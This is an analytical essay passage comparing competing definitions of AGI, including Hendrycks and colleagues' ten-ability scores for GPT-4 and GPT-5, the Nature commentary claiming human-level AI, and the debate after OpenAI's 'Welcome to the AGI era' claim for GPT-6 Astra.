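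"Levels of AGI" rates autonomy separately from performance, on a scale from tools to agents, because people can use the same model as either. A system that only answered questions could therefore reach a high level of performance. It would still have to learn new skills, but the definition sets no minimum time for retaining them.

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). This definition requires autonomy but doesn't mention learning, which much valuable work requires. For example, a clerk who never remembered which clients want an order number would have trouble outperforming one who did.

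### Scoring ten abilities

The most detailed definition is in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus. It defines an AGI as an AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. The definition leaves out economic value because a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

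To make its definition of AGI measurable, the paper uses ten broad abilities from a theory that psychologists developed over more than a century of testing people. Each ability counts for 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
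| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information from recent experience and keep it. One part of it resembles the invoice problem, since the system has to apply a user's corrections consistently without a reminder. Both models scored zero on every part.

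A system that can't store new memories can score at most 90%, so it can't be an AGI by this definition. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that even 90% would be misleading, because such a system would have a form of amnesia. The total also depends on adding the ten scores. Using their geometric mean (the tenth root of their product) instead would reduce GPT-5's total from 57% to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues also compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and multiplication fits that comparison better than addition.

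It is unclear whether notes would earn points. Hendrycks and colleagues call long context windows and searchable records "capability contortions", meaning ways to use one strength to make up for a weakness elsewhere. They suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights. But one of their sample tests asks the system to format a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week, and a product that had saved the standard in a file could do this. Whether it earned the points might depend on whether the grader looked only at the balance sheet or also considered how the product remembered the standard.

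The definition gives no points for acting on one's own initiative. It gives one point for planning, and its example is a travel itinerary that the user asks for. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition excludes autonomous agency but doesn't specify whether performance in response to prompts is enough.

The scores are now old. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' official website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), from November, still used the 2025 figures. The best current models would almost certainly score higher than 57%. For example, GPT-5 got no credit for inferring a hidden rule from feedback, which newer models do throughout ARC-AGI-3.

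### The oracle of Delphi

In February 2026, *Nature* published the commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* by the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen. They concluded that it does. They take general intelligence to mean enough breadth and depth of ability, judged against clear cases such as people, who have it, and pocket calculators, which don't.

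They sort the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for their university. The first is ordinary conversation. The second is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. They say that the leading models have reached the first two tiers and that general intelligence doesn't require the third.

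Chen and colleagues concede that language models don't form their own goals, and that even coding agents typically act only after a user gives them a task. But they write that "intelligence does not require autonomy", in a passage that a commenter quotes under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. They compare the models to the oracle of Delphi, which they treat as a system that gives accurate answers only when asked. They therefore accept much of the claim that language models are oracles, but deny that this counts against the models' intelligence.

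That is a reasonable view of intelligence, since even Solomonoff's ideal predictor has no goals. But the commentary starts from an informal definition of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. Running a company's accounts for a year involves a lot of thinking, and a system that only answers questions can't do it alone. Daniel Story, another commenter, similarly argues that a disembodied alien might be intelligent and still not meet the definition, if controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks humans do. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, also objects that the commentary slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI".

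Will Conner, the reader who quoted the Delphi passage, thinks general intelligence may require forming new goals in response to new situations and pursuing them adaptively. Conner says the commentary gives little argument against this view, but doesn't claim to know it is right. Agents of late 2026 partly meet this condition. They form new intermediate goals when a repair fails, but people usually set their final goals.

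### Slow learners and people with amnesia

In their commentary, Chen and colleagues also answer the objection that models need far more data than children do. They argue that a chess player who took ten years to become a master is as good as one who took a single year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi replies on Daily Nous that the difference between a child and a language model is too large for this analogy, and suggests that they learn by different means.

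The chess example works if intelligence means what someone can do now. By Chollet's definition, however, the player who needed one year is more intelligent if both started with the same knowledge. The example also leaves out later learning. The slower master can still learn a new opening this week and use it in next month's tournament, whereas a model with fixed weights can do this only if someone saves the opening in a note.

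Perhaps even that isn't necessary for intelligence. David Duffy, another reader, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that severely impairs the formation of new memories, and doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence. The case of Henry Molaison supports this. He lost most of his ability to form lasting new memories after brain surgery in 1953, but two years later he scored 112 on an intelligence test, above the average of 100. However, he couldn't live independently.

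Molaison's case makes it hard to argue that intelligence requires lasting learning. It also explains why Hendrycks and colleagues include memory in their definition of AGI, since they want to know whether a system has the full range of a healthy adult's abilities.

### Behaving as if intelligent

Other critics object to judging intelligence by behaviour at all. Chen and colleagues argue that we credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and that we should treat machines the same way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin answers on Daily Nous that a large enough table of stored replies could pass any typed test, but nobody would call the table intelligent. No such table could exist, because 50,000 possible tokens allow about 10⁹⁴ messages of 20 tokens, and the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin considers this irrelevant,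 because the example only has to show that good answers and intelligence are different things.

Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, adds that engineers build language models to produce the signs of thought that such tests look for. Using the same standard to build a system and to evaluate it is circular. This is a good objection to treating conversation as evidence of thought. Johnson reports that in a March 2025 Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, much more often than they did the actual humans. Such a test probably measures how well a participant matches the judges' expectations of a human.

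The objection is weaker when the result doesn't depend on a reader's impression. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or doesn't, and that a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to tell from one that can. Salvaggio is more concerned with tasks such as consoling a lonely person, where the words matter less than who says them. Testing whether a system can act or learn is mostly like testing whether it can code. We can check whether a customer got a correct invoice, and whether Friday's invoice includes the order number.

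### The definitions compared

| Definition | Requires action | Requires lasting learning | Met by current systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Yes | Yes, for as long as an environment lasts | No threshold to meet |
| Chollet and ARC Prize | Not stated, but their latest test does | Yes, though for how long is unstated | Not shown |
| Morris and colleagues | No, autonomy has a separate scale | Learning, but for how long is unstated | "Emerging" level, yes; "competent" level, disputed |
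| OpenAI's charter | Yes | Only as far as the work needs it | Disputed |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | No initiative required | Yes; disputed whether notes count | Not by GPT-5; no official score for newer models |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | Disputed; the authors say yes |

A model that gives good enough answers can meet a requirement to act, because a developer can add a harness that turns its answers into actions. Software can also give a model notes to learn from, but current agents improve only modestly with them on many tasks. The best case for calling current systems AGI therefore relies mostly on definitions that don't require lasting learning.

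### "Welcome to the AGI era"

The dispute became much more public on 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." Fried (2026) reports in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies. In its written announcement, OpenAI more cautiously called Astra "a new generation of intelligence".

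Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived." Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. AGI Society found that neither Huang's statement nor Brockman's included a definition or test.

Some of the objections relied on different definitions of AGI. In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, said he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive abilities. He expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do but Astra can't. One such failure would disqualify Astra if an AGI had to match people at everything, but not if it only had to outperform them at most valuable work.

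Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, disputed Brockman's claim using the definition in OpenAI's own charter. By that definition, the claim was premature. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. It gave no human scores for comparison, so people might do worse. But in October, OpenAI's agents, working without help, still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that its own staff gave them. Much valuable work is also physical.

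Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that independent researchers also warned that Astra's record scores relied on heavily optimised prompts. That may be true of some tests, but Astra also scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the same harness used for all companies' models.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years earlier. He told Musser that generality and level of ability are separate. A calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do almost anything. Ben Goertzel, a researcher who helped popularize the term "AGI", disagrees. He has used Astra and says that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. The first point shows at most that Astra isn't superhuman, and most definitions of AGI don't require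 superhuman ability. A lack of creativity would count against it under any definition that covers the full range of human thought.

OpenAI once had a practical reason to define AGI, because some provisions of its agreement with Microsoft depended on it. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a report that the two companies had considered a threshold of $100 billion in profit. By September 2026 the contract no longer depended on the term. When asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026).
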